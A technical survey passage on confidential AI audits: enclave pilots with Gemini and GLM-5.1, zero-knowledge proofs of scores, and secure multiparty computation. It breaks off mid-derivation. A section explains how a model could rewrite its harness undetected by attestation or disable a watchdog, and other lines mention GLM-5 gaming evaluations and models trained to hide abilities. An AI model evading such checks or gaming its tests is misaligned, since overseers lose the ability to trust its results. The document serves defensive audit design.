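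The uninspected code is the most serious departure from the design. Trask and colleagues wanted to run Gemini with only the operations available in open libraries, but decided that rewriting it would take too much engineering for this project. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. But the design included the allow-list because the developer's own code might pass the questions to the developer. Google's server communicated through a local channel inside the machine, so it didn't need a network connection, but the technical report doesn't explain whether anything would have stopped it from opening one.

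The gaps also overlap, because Google owned the model, wrote the uninspected code, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to work together against the user. That is a reasonable assumption for a hospital storing records in someone else's cloud. Here the cloud company was also the company under test, so it had its own reason to want the questions. The 2025 attacks on enclaves required physical access to the server, which Google has in its own data centres.

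Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and it would have gained little by doing so with an old, small model. The pilot probably protected the prompts from ordinary logging and from employees who were not trying to defeat an enclave. Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see the test prompts, so Isaac and colleagues go too far when they write that it "cannot see" them.

Running the next pilot on another company's cloud would remove much of the doubt. Independent attestation would be easier to arrange, because the report describes how each side could check the measurements without a central service.

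There is also no sign that anyone confirmed that the enclave held the same weights Google's customers use. For a model already on sale, the auditor could easily check this by sending the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the commercial service and comparing the answers.

### Overhead and depth of access

Trask and colleagues did not measure the enclave's computing overhead, but took their figure of less than 5% from a 2023 article on Nvidia's technical blog. The 2024 report also takes its figure of less than 5% from an outside source. One benchmark of an H100 with Intel TDX, the combination used in the Gemini pilot, found losses more than twice as large, though even those would hardly matter in an audit.

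The 2026 report's claim that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck is better supported. The 27 minutes of discussion in 2024 are evidence for it, although they cover only the review of a small program. The Gemini pilot involved four outside organisations and Google's security, legal and engineering staff, so it must have taken far more work, but the report gives no hours for any of it.

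AVERI and Singapore's institute received only the model's answers. They could not read activations, use gradients, see logits or fine-tune the model, so they had black-box access. They had less access than AL1 requires, because they tested only one finished version of the model. An auditor could have got the same kind of answers by buying access to Gemini, but Google could then have seen the questions.

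The pilot therefore kept the auditor's questions secret without giving the auditor deeper access to the model. Trask and colleagues propose double-blind evaluation for auditors who would otherwise ask for the weights, but they tested only the part that keeps questions secret. In principle, the auditor's program could also train a probe inside the enclave, but the auditor would need to know enough about the hidden architecture to specify which activations to use.

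### A model that tampers with its test

The 2026 report ends its discussion by speculating about dangerous tests, such as those of hacking ability. If a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or its harness (the program that runs the test and gives the model its tasks), the enclave's hash would no longer match, and the machine "would immediately come to a halt". METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that this danger is real.

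Attestation does not provide the proposed safeguard, because the enclave hashes its software only as it loads. Suppose the harness has the hash m when the enclave starts, and both sides check m and send their secrets. Later, the model finds a flaw and rewrites part of the harness in memory. The enclave does not recompute the hash, so if the auditor asks for a new attestation report, it will still contain m.

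Trask and colleagues give an example of this weakness, warning that if an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after outsiders have received the signed hash. A model that changed the code from inside would escape notice for the same reason. The weights are even less protected because they arrive after the software check, so the hash doesn't cover them.

A mismatch also wouldn't stop the machine by itself. Some enclaves, including Intel's, let software add new measurements while it runs, but only if a program takes them. Anyone who requests the attestation report can see the values, but a person or another program has to act on them.

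Developers could come close to what the report describes by making the harness and weights read-only while the test runs, or by adding a small watchdog program that hashes them at intervals and shuts the machine down if anything changes. At two gigabytes a second, hashing an 80-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds, so the watchdog could check every minute or so. Attestation would then be useful, because both sides could confirm that the watchdog was running at the start. However, the watchdog would have to be out of the model's reach, because a model that could rewrite its harness might also be able to disable the watchdog.

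An enclave also makes a dangerous model harder to monitor. People outside it can't see in, so the developer's staff could not watch the model at work as they could on an ordinary server. Any monitoring would have to be part of the code that both sides approved in advance. The enclave's network rules could still keep the model from reaching other computers, but an ordinary isolated machine can enforce the same rules.

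### Larger models, grants and standards

Trask and colleagues plan to move from one GPU to groups of servers. Holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take at least 13 H100s, and so at least two of the usual eight-GPU servers. Groups that large would need newer GPUs or extra protection for the H100's unencrypted links.

They also plan to hide the model's architecture through deferred execution. The 2024 report suggested using NNsight for this, but NNsight would first have to stop sending users an outline of the model. The project's long-term goal is still something like the browser padlock that participants asked for in 2024.

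Most of the known money for this work comes from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a two-year grant of $10,943,400 for OpenMined to use PySyft and secure enclaves in evaluations of frontier models, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined Software for AI Audits* describes an earlier grant of $6 million for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems. OpenMined credits Coefficient Giving with funding the work from early prototypes to the Gemini pilot. It also thanks Google, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for early funding and support. Beers and Toner worked at the Georgetown center when they described the 2024 pilot. Almost everything published about the two pilots therefore comes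 from participants or early supporters.

On 27 March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards institute NIST, announced a research agreement with OpenMined. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or test must stay confidential, and will use PySyft in evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The announcement lists trade secrets, data protection and national security among the reasons for confidentiality. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effect on productivity. The announcement does not name a developer, a model or a date for the first evaluation.

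## Reading a model's activations inside an enclave: the GLM-5.1 test

Google's pilot hid the auditors' questions but gave them only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, wants to use enclaves to show auditors a model's internals as well. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes the design. Pour Demain has tried part of it on GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model with about 744 billion weights.

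### An enclave, an interface and an egress pipeline

The design adds two parts to an enclave. An *Evaluation Instrumentation Interface* lets the auditor request certain signals from the model but never the weights, and an egress pipeline restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

The enclave can't replace the pipeline, because a language model in an enclave can still reveal confidential inputs in its answers, as Duddu and He (2026) found in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They had to train the model against this and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious outputs.

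McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the interface offers four signals. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves for the test.

| Signal | What the auditor gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | The numbers that leave chosen layers | Training a probe for deception |
| Steering | The model's answers after the auditor adds a vector to its activations | Checking whether the model behaves differently when it is less suspicious of being tested |
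| Expert routing | A record of which parts of the model handled each token | Finding a part that becomes active only on one subject |
| Input gradients | How the output would change with the input | Searching for prompts that defeat the safeguards |

Expert routing exists only in mixture-of-experts models, such as GLM-5.1. Many layers of these models contain a set of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. GLM-5.1 uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, according to vLLM's *GLM-5.1*. If a layer had 256 experts and used eight at a time, recording the router's choices would take eight bytes per token, while an activation vector of 8,192 numbers takes 16,384 bytes. Routing records are therefore much easier to let out of an enclave, but the auditor learns much less from them.

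Pour Demain's paper includes a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. It also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another.

Pour Demain considers enclave technology ready for production, but it describes the interface as "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation" and recommends a small pilot facility to build and test it. Its judgement about enclaves is sound on speed and availability, since several companies already sell access to large models running in them. But it overrates their security against a hostile host, given the attacks of autumn 2025 and ANSSI's advice not to rely on enclaves against a host you distrust.

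### How vllm-lens reads a model

For the test, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that adds interpretability functions to the vLLM serving program. The institute built it partly because some behaviours appear only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites research that found that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.1, gamed its evaluations while smaller models did not.

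A request to the tool works like this:

1. The auditor sends a prompt and names the layers to read. To steer the model, the auditor also sends a vector and the layers to add it to.
2. The tool attaches a *hook* to the model's layers. A hook is a small piece of Python code that runs whenever its layer finishes.
3. vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, so the hook works out which ones belong to this request. It copies their activations or adds the vector to them, and leaves the others alone.
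4. The tool moves the copies from the GPU to the main processor's memory, compresses them without losing information, and returns them with the model's answer.

In Pour Demain's design, the results of step 4 have to pass through the egress pipeline before they reach the auditor.

The institute used the tool on ordinary machines to run three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations with GLM-5. The run took 5 minutes and 43 seconds on five servers with four H100 GPUs each. If it took a third longer in an enclave, it would finish in less than eight minutes.

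The test covered at most two of the proposed interface's four signals. Vllm-lens reads and changes the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, which is enough for activation capture and steering. Expert routing would need new hooks, and input gradients would need the model to run backwards, which vLLM isn't designed to do.

Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs in one of Tinfoil's enclaves. The model takes up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than eight H200s can hold, and vLLM's recipe for that format uses 16. So the test probably used a compressed version with about one byte per weight.

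The test also used H200 GPUs, which belong to the Hopper generation and don't encrypt the links between GPUs. Someone with physical access to the server could in principle have tapped those links. This did not matter for a public model, but it would for a closed one.

### Why hooks are expensive in an enclave

When a model runs on a GPU, the main processor has to start each operation with an instruction called a *launch*, and producing one token takes hundreds or thousands of launches. To save time, vLLM normally records the whole sequence once as a *CUDA graph*, which the GPU then replays after a single instruction.

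A replay runs only GPU operations, so it skips the Python code in the hooks. Vllm-lens therefore turns the recordings off and makes vLLM send every instruction separately, a slower method called *eager mode*.

In an enclave every instruction has to cross the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU. On a B300, a newer GPU than the H200, Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds per launch outside an enclave and 26 inside. If each token needs 1,000 launches, the enclave adds

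1,000 × (26 − 7.4) µs = 18.6 ms

to every token in eager mode. With a recording it adds the 18.6 microseconds of a single launch, plus the cost of moving the data. NVIDIA also acknowledges that confidential mode amplifies the cost of launches, and has helped extend the use of recordings in the SGLang serving program for that reason.

The slowdown per launch was about 2x on H200s and 3.5x on B300s, so the same test on newer GPUs would probably have shown higher overhead.

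### The timings

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time of GLM-5.1 with hooks attached. Their more detailed results suggest that the figure for GLM-5.1 was 33.4%, and that the 38.3% came from a second, unnamed and probably smaller model. They published times in seconds only for the second model.

| Setup | Outside the enclave | Inside | Added by the enclave | Inside, compared with ordinary serving outside |
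|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving, with recordings | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 1.1 times |
| Eager mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | 4.8 times |
| Eager mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 4.9 times |

The middle row shows that eager mode alone accounts for nearly all of the extra overhead and that the hooks add little. Outside the enclave, the run with hooks was slightly faster than the run without them, probably because of random variation.

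The last column matters more to an auditor than the 38%. Reading activations in the enclave took almost five times as long as ordinary serving outside it:

2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9

Most of the increase came from switching to vllm-lens, which added 1.12 seconds. The enclave then added another 0.60 seconds, twelve times the 0.05 seconds it added during ordinary serving. At these rates, a job that takes 10 hours with ordinary serving would take 35 hours with hooks and 49 hours with hooks in an enclave.

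That is probably close to a worst case. The UK institute found vllm-lens only about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model on one GPU. The difference may come from how many requests ran at once. A launch takes about the same time however many requests share it, so a GPU handling many requests spends a smaller share of its time waiting for instructions. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not give the number of requests in their runs, but there were probably few, since the times were only a second or two. GLM-5.1's size should also help, because a larger model does more arithmetic per launch.

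Auditors can avoid much of the remaining overhead by generating answers first and reading the activations afterwards. Generating a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model, but a single pass over the finished text gives the activations for every token. The example in the vllm-lens documentation reads the activations of an existing conversation this way, generating only one new token. To benefit fully, auditors would have to generate the answers with recordings turned on, then restart the model with hooks. This approach doesn't work for steering, which has to change the activations while the model writes.

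McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and replaying recordings for the rest. If an auditor needed one layer out of 80, eager mode's overhead would then apply to only a small part of the model. Nobody has yet reported doing this.

OpenMined's event announcement *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives a much lower overhead of 5–7% extra inference time on a model with 744 billion weights. That range includes the 6.7% that McCann-Sayles and Verma report for GLM-5.1 in ordinary serving, so it probably leaves out the time needed to read activations. Policymakers who heard only that figure would underestimate how much a deeper audit slows inference.

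All the timings above come from an account by Tinfoil's staff, and Tinfoil sells the platform it was measuring. Pour Demain, which ran the test, describes it in its own technical brief. The explanation is more convincing than any single number because Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown in eager mode with other models, though they also work for Tinfoil.

### No secrets and no attacker

Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so a leak during the test would have harmed no one. The Gemini pilot protected real secrets but did not give access to the model's internals, and nobody has publicly reported a test that did both. Doing both would add work that neither test required, such as hiding the architecture from an auditor who has to name layers to read their activations.

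McCann-Sayles and Verma also report that Pour Demain demonstrated the access controls from its design, but they do not mention anyone trying to defeat them. A useful trial would give a skilled team an auditor's account and a week to extract as much of the weights as possible, using any request the interface accepts. With an open model, the organisers could check the extracted weights against the real ones.

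The size of the possible leak is also unknown. Pour Demain says the egress pipeline bounds the risk of extraction, but a developer needs that bound in bytes for it to be useful. At the compression factors that Brown and colleagues reported, GLM-5.1's weights would shrink from 1.5 terabytes to between 15 and 93 gigabytes. A limit for the whole audit would have to be well below 15 gigabytes, and nobody has published one or tested how much useful auditing it would allow.

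Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September, so the people behind the two approaches now work together. OpenMined's announcement of a 16 November event in Brussels lists a proposal for a European pilot, which would be an obvious place to try both. Two staff members of the EU's AI Office were due to join the event's panel.

### Exploring without approval for every step

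Reading activations is most useful when the auditor can follow up on surprises. An auditor who sees a strange pattern in layer 40 may want to look at a single attention head next, but vllm-lens has no hook for that. The institute says AI coding agents can add one fairly easily. But in an enclave, adding a hook changes the software, so its hash no longer matches the one both sides approved. Someone has to review the new version and start again.

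Giving the auditor a command line inside the enclave would remove the delay but also most of the protection, because attestation covers only the software loaded at the start. Confidential Containers, a widely used free system for running programs in enclaves, disables remote command lines in production for this reason.

In *INTCC*, Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a way around this called *interactive confidential computing*. They had in mind a company that lets outsiders analyse its private data, but the same roles apply in an audit, where the developer owns the secrets and the auditor is the outsider.

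INTCC splits the enclave in two. In one part, the *controller*, the auditor can type any code at all, and nobody has to trust it. The other part, the *runtime*, holds the secret data and does all the calculations on it. Attestation covers the runtime, whose code does not change. The controller never receives the data, only random labels called *handles* that stand for it. An auditor's session might look like this:

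```python
h = activations(statements, layer=40)
print(h)                      # shows only a handle
probe = train(h[:800], truth[:800])
print(probe)                  # shows only a handle
print(accuracy(probe, h[800:], truth[800:]))   # 0.93
```

When the auditor calls `train`, the controller sends the runtime the name of the operation and the handles. The runtime looks up the activations they refer to, trains the probe, stores it, and sends back a handle for it. The auditor can write the next line after seeing the last result, as on an ordinary computer.

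The runtime also gives every object one of five sensitivity levels, from raw secrets at the top to public results at the bottom. Anything calculated from several objects takes the highest level among them:

l_out = l₁ ⊔ l₂ ⊔ … ⊔ lₖ

Here ⊔ means "the higher of the two", so the probe counts as secret because the activations do. Only functions on an approved list can lower the level, and only objects at the lowest level can leave as actual numbers. In the example, `accuracy` would be on that list. The runtime blocks every other way out, including files and network connections.

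With PySyft, the developer approves each program, whereas with INTCC it would approve a short list of ways for results to leave the enclave. The auditor could then run any analysis the runtime supports without asking again. An accuracy score on 200 statements carries less than eight bits, so a million scores would come to about one megabyte, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights.

INTCC also hides the auditor's methods from the developer. The runtime records every operation and puts a hash of the record into the attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that every recorded operation followed the rules, which the developer can check without learning what the auditor tried. Generating the proof took about nine seconds in each experiment for which Bing and colleagues reported a timing breakdown. That is acceptable once per session but too slow to repeat after every command.

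Bing and colleagues tested the system on an AMD enclave with one H100. Fine-tuning took less than 5% longer than in an ordinary enclave, and data analysis less than 17% longer. The largest models they tested had about 8 billion weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GLM-5.1. The system blocked every attempt to print secret data, save it to files or send it over the network, but these attacks were simple and came from the people who built the system.

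Using INTCC to protect a model would require new approved functions. The existing ones mask names in text or add noise to statistics, which protects people in a dataset but not a model's weights. A developer might approve one function that returns a probe's accuracy if the test set has at least 100 statements, and another for reading the model's answers, which also count as secret under the rules. If too few functions are approved, the auditor is again limited to a fixed set of results.

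INTCC also does not stop *covert channels*, such as an operation whose running time depends on a secret number. These channels matter mainly for short secrets. If an auditor could extract 1,000 bits a second by timing operations, copying 744 gigabytes would take about 190 years, but the model's width would leak almost at once.

*Auditor in a box* instead has an open-source language model in an enclave carry out commands that both sides have agreed on. The model would examine the secret material and report back, so the auditor would not need to see it. However, Duddu and He's finding applies to this model too. An auditor who could get it to quote the material would get around the agreement, so its reports would need the same output limits as any other result.

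## Zero-knowledge proofs of audit results

An auditor who uses an enclave has to trust the chip and whoever guards the machine. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer runs the test on its own ordinary computers and then proves that it reported the true score, without revealing the weights. The guarantee depends on cryptography, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash. Blockchain developers did much to advance these proofs, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), and some cryptocurrencies use them to show that secret payments follow the rules.

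### One accuracy audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of 400 multiple-choice biology questions a closed model answers correctly.

1. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can be a hash of the weights W joined to a secret random number s, so that c = H(W ‖ s). The developer cannot later find different weights that give the same c. The random number stops outsiders from hashing likely files and comparing the results.
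2. The auditor sends the questions and the correct answers.
3. The developer runs the model and counts 310 correct answers.
4. The developer computes a proof that it knows some W and s that hash to c, and that the model with weights W answers 310 of these questions correctly.
5. The auditor runs a small checking program on c, the questions, the score and the proof. If the true count were 309, the developer would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

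The auditor learns the score and usually the model's architecture, but not the weights or activations. The developer learns the questions, because it has to run the model on them. This kind of proof hides only the developer's secrets, while an enclave can hide both sides'. Anyone who has the questions can repeat step 5, even years later.

The developer also has to decide whether to reveal the model's answers. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes the options. If the developer hands over the answers with a proof for each question, the auditor can analyse the answers further and might find, for example, that a face recognition system with good overall accuracy works better on white and male faces. But someone could also use the answers to distil the model. To prevent that, the developer can add a final proof that releases only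 the score. This takes more computation, and the auditor must also check the scoring code.

### Checking without repeating the calculation

The proof would be of little use if checking it took as much work as running the model. Random checks avoid this. Suppose the developer claims that Z is the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, X and Y. Repeating the multiplication takes about 550 billion small multiplications. The auditor can instead pick a random list of 8,192 numbers, v, and check that

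X(Yv) = Zv

This takes about 200 million multiplications, roughly 2,700 times fewer. If Z contains an error, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Proof systems apply the same idea to numbers the auditor can't see. The developer first commits to every number in the calculation, and only then learns which random values the check will use, so it can't tailor its errors to them. In practice, the developer computes the random values itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages. Extra random numbers mask the few values the auditor does see.

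### Whole numbers, rounding and lookups

Neural networks are poorly suited to this method. Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12. Models use fractions, and their results vary slightly with the hardware and how the server groups requests. The developer therefore has to build a whole-number version of the model by multiplying its numbers by a scale factor and rounding.

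Matrix multiplication survives the conversion well. Rounding is harder because it isn't an addition or a multiplication. To prove that b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use the equation

2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 17 and c = 5, this gives 39 = 10 × 3 + 9, so b = 3. Without the condition on r, a dishonest developer could claim that b = 2 and r = 19. The proof enforces the condition with a *lookup*, which shows that r appears in a table of permitted values.

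Lookups also handle nonlinear functions such as the exponential in softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The table lists inputs with their outputs, and the proof shows that each pair used in the calculation appears there. Softmax also needs care with precision. Suppose the exponentials of two logits are ½ and 1, so the correct probabilities are ⅓ and ⅔. With a scale factor of 1,000, the exponentials become 500 and 1,000, and their sum is 1,500. Dividing by the sum and rounding gives 0 and 1. If the developer multiplies by 1,000 again before dividing, the results are 333 and 667. Attention also uses softmax, and in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a language model was trained, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time on models with just over a billion weights.

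Wrapping also makes some false equations hold. With p = 7, 3 × 4 = 5 holds because 12 wraps around to 5. A developer could exploit this to change a result and still pass the check, so the proof also has to show that every intermediate number stays below p. In total, a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens run through the 32-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-32B requires about 700 billion lookups, or some 43 million per token, according to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

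### Two audit systems from 2024

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, covers training as well as testing. The developer commits to each training example and to a training order derived from public random numbers. It then proves every training step and publishes a commitment to the final weights. After that, an auditor can propose any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the output with a proof.

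The tests covered image classifiers and a film recommender with two main layers. Training in whole numbers lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision and 328 seconds at eight times that precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

| Audit | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the recommender rank a given film unexpectedly low? | $0.42 to within 5 percentage points, $10.59 to within 1 |
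| Copyright | Does any of about 1,000 training photographs resemble a protected one? | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456, mostly for training twice |

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the most expensive of these costs 0.07% of an average financial audit of a large American company. The audited model was tiny, though, so the comparison understates the cost of auditing a larger one. ZkAudit also reveals the architecture, and it can't detect whether a developer has planted a backdoor in the training data. The public random order does stop the developer from planting a backdoor by choosing the order of the examples.

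South and colleagues built a general tool for proving test results. It converts a model from a standard file format into equations and lookups, and puts a hash of the weights into every proof. Creating a proof took 0.3 seconds per image for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For the largest language model they tried, a version of nanoGPT with only 250,000 weights, it took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) per token. The file needed to create the nanoGPT proofs took up 219 gigabytes, and checking a proof took 2.7 seconds. At that rate, proving 400 one-token answers would take almost 13 days on one machine.

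Both systems rely on random numbers that more than 75 volunteers generated together in advance. Someone who knew all the volunteers' secrets could forge proofs, but one volunteer deleting their secret is enough to prevent this.

### From 250,000 weights to 400 billion

Proving has become much faster since then. zkLLM, a 2024 system designed for language models, takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought zero-knowledge proofs had to become more efficient before auditors could rely on them at scale, and in April *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of weights "computationally prohibitive". Two systems made that judgement out of date in November.

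The first is FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to a model and prove that each reply came from that model. FlashProve proves replies from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be the largest language model anyone has produced such proofs for. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model and uses about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token. The second is Solberg's Sable, which also runs on one graphics processor.

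| System and model | Weights | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

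FlashProve ran on one H100 GPU and needed about 260 gigabytes of system memory. Sable ran on an RTX PRO 6000, a newer workstation GPU, and one CPU core checked its proof in 19 seconds.

Proving is still far slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in its own whole-number version. FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server needs to read the same text, according to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*. For a short audit this is affordable. If each of the 400 questions fills a window of 1,024 tokens and the answer is one letter, FlashProve needs

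400 × 1,024 ÷ 111 tokens per second ≈ 3,700 seconds

or about an hour on one H100, against less than a minute without proofs.

Long answers are harder to check. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices between tokens and the point where the model stopped, but its longest test was 16,384 tokens. Tests of AI agents often produce much longer records than either system has handled.

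Sable is also unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them, which is only fifty audits of 400 questions. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before the developer needs a new one. The FlashProve paper verifies the mathematics of the protocol in Lean, a proof checker, but only tests the programs that carry it out, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

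### The committed model and the deployed model

A proof about the committed model does not stop the developer from selling a different one. South and colleagues would let customers or auditors challenge individual replies. The developer then has to prove that the committed model gives that reply to that prompt. If another model wrote 10% of the replies, 30 random challenges would include at least one of them with a probability of 96%:

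1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Proofs can follow the replies by minutes or hours, so customers need not wait.

Challenges work only if customers receive the whole-number version of the model. On text from Wikipedia, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve the figure was 90.6–93.2%. One different token changes the text that follows, so an honest developer that served the ordinary model would fail many challenges on long replies. Serving the whole-number version would solve this, though it would lower quality somewhat. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

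Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking the ordinary model instead. FlashProve-Next records intermediate results while the server runs normally, then proves that a random sample of the steps is correct to within the expected rounding error. With the default settings, a developer that cheats on half the computation has less than one chance in a trillion of passing, even after an enormous number of attempts. A developer that cheats on slightly less than half is not guaranteed to be caught. Lowering that threshold to 10% makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps the weights hidden.

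Attestation from an enclave can tie the deployed model to the committed one far more cheaply, provided that customers trust the hardware.

### Bad tests and leaked questions

Like an enclave, a proof will confirm a misleading score if the developer has trained the model to do well on a known benchmark or to hide an ability. It helps if the auditor, not the developer, chooses the questions. If the questions have to stay secret from the public, South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of them, with separate proofs of facts about the set. An auditor could use these proofs to show how many questions cover each subject. A developer that dislikes its score can also withhold the proof, so the two sides should agree beforehand that a missing proof counts as a failure.

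To show that the developer did not train on the test, the auditor can write the questions after the developer publishes its commitment. The weights are fixed by then, so the exact questions can't have influenced them, although similar ones may have. But the developer sees the questions when it runs the test, so the auditor can use each question only once. An auditor who wants to reuse a test should choose an enclave.

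A proof of training could give the same assurance for older tests. In ZkAudit, the agreed function could search the committed training data for the test questions, much as the copyright audit searched for similar pictures. This is not yet practical for a frontier model. *zkLLMPoT* takes 131 seconds to prove training on 512 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a training run on a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years. Proving a random sample of the training steps would be feasible, but the sample could miss the steps that contained the test questions.

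### Exploration and tests on internals

Proofs suit tests that both sides can specify in advance. Each new analysis needs a new set of equations, and the prover incurs the 40- to 90-fold overhead every time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others may want to recheck, and sampling or enclaves for large, continuous workloads. A more basic problem for exploratory audits is that the proof hides the activations that would suggest what to try next.

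The auditor could explore the model first, on the developer's premises or in an enclave, and ask for proofs only of the results that go into the report. If proving a run takes 50 times as much computation as the run itself, proving 1% of the runs adds 50% to the total computation.

The proven results could include tests on the model's internals. If the auditor has trained a probe to detect false statements from the activations at layer 40, the developer could prove that the probe classified 186 of 200 new statements correctly without revealing anything else about the activations. The proof already has to cover that layer's activations, so the probe adds only 8,192 multiplications per statement to the billions that the model performs for each token. At FlashProve's speed, the whole proof would take about half an hour if each statement filled its own window.

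Nobody seems to have done this with a large language model, but the 2024 systems proved similar things on a small scale. ZkAudit's copyright audit compared features extracted from images, not the images. South and colleagues proved the computation in the second half of an image generator, starting from internal representations that the tester can choose, which resembles patching or steering a language model. ZkAudit also proved the computation of gradients and training steps, so a proof of fine-tuning is possible in principle, at a much higher cost.

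The whole-number version again causes trouble, because its activations differ slightly from those of the ordinary model. The auditor would have to train the probe on the whole-number version, or check that a probe trained on the ordinary one still works. If the developer trains the probe in private, it could be too weak to detect a real problem, and the proof would still correctly show that it found nothing. The developer would then also have to prove that it trained the probe using a method and a set of statements that the auditor had fixed.

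## Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

*Secure multiparty computation* and *homomorphic encryption* can protect both sides' secrets without the special hardware that enclaves depend on, whereas zero-knowledge proofs leave the auditor's questions exposed. In secure multiparty computation, the developer and the auditor split every secret number between them and calculate on the pieces. In homomorphic encryption, one side encrypts its data and the other calculates on the encrypted numbers. Both methods are very slow for language models.

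### Multiplying a secret weight by a secret input

Suppose the developer holds one weight, 7, and the auditor holds one input, 12. They want to multiply them without showing each other their numbers. They agree to use whole numbers that wrap around at 100, so that 107 counts as 7.

The developer picks a random number, 62, and sends it to the auditor. The developer keeps 45, because 45 + 62 = 107, which wraps to 7. Cryptographers call the two pieces *shares*. The auditor's 62 is random, so it reveals nothing about the weight. The auditor splits 12 the same way, sending 31 to the developer and keeping 81.

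Someone also has to prepare two random numbers, a = 38 and b = 5, and their product c = 190, which wraps to 90. Neither side may know these numbers, so each side receives only a share of each number.

| | Developer's share | Auditor's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 45 | 62 | 7 |
| Input x | 31 | 81 | 12 |
| a | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| b | 71 | 34 | 5 |
| c | 53 | 37 | 90 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of w, which gives 25 and 44. They exchange the results and learn that w − a = 69.
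2. They do the same with x and b, get 60 and 47, and learn that x − b = 7.
3. The developer computes 53 + 69 × 71 + 7 × 20 + 69 × 7 = 5,575, which wraps to 75.
4. The auditor computes 37 + 69 × 34 + 7 × 18 = 2,509, which wraps to 9.

The two results add up to 84, which is 7 × 12. The method works because, with d = w − a and e = x − b,

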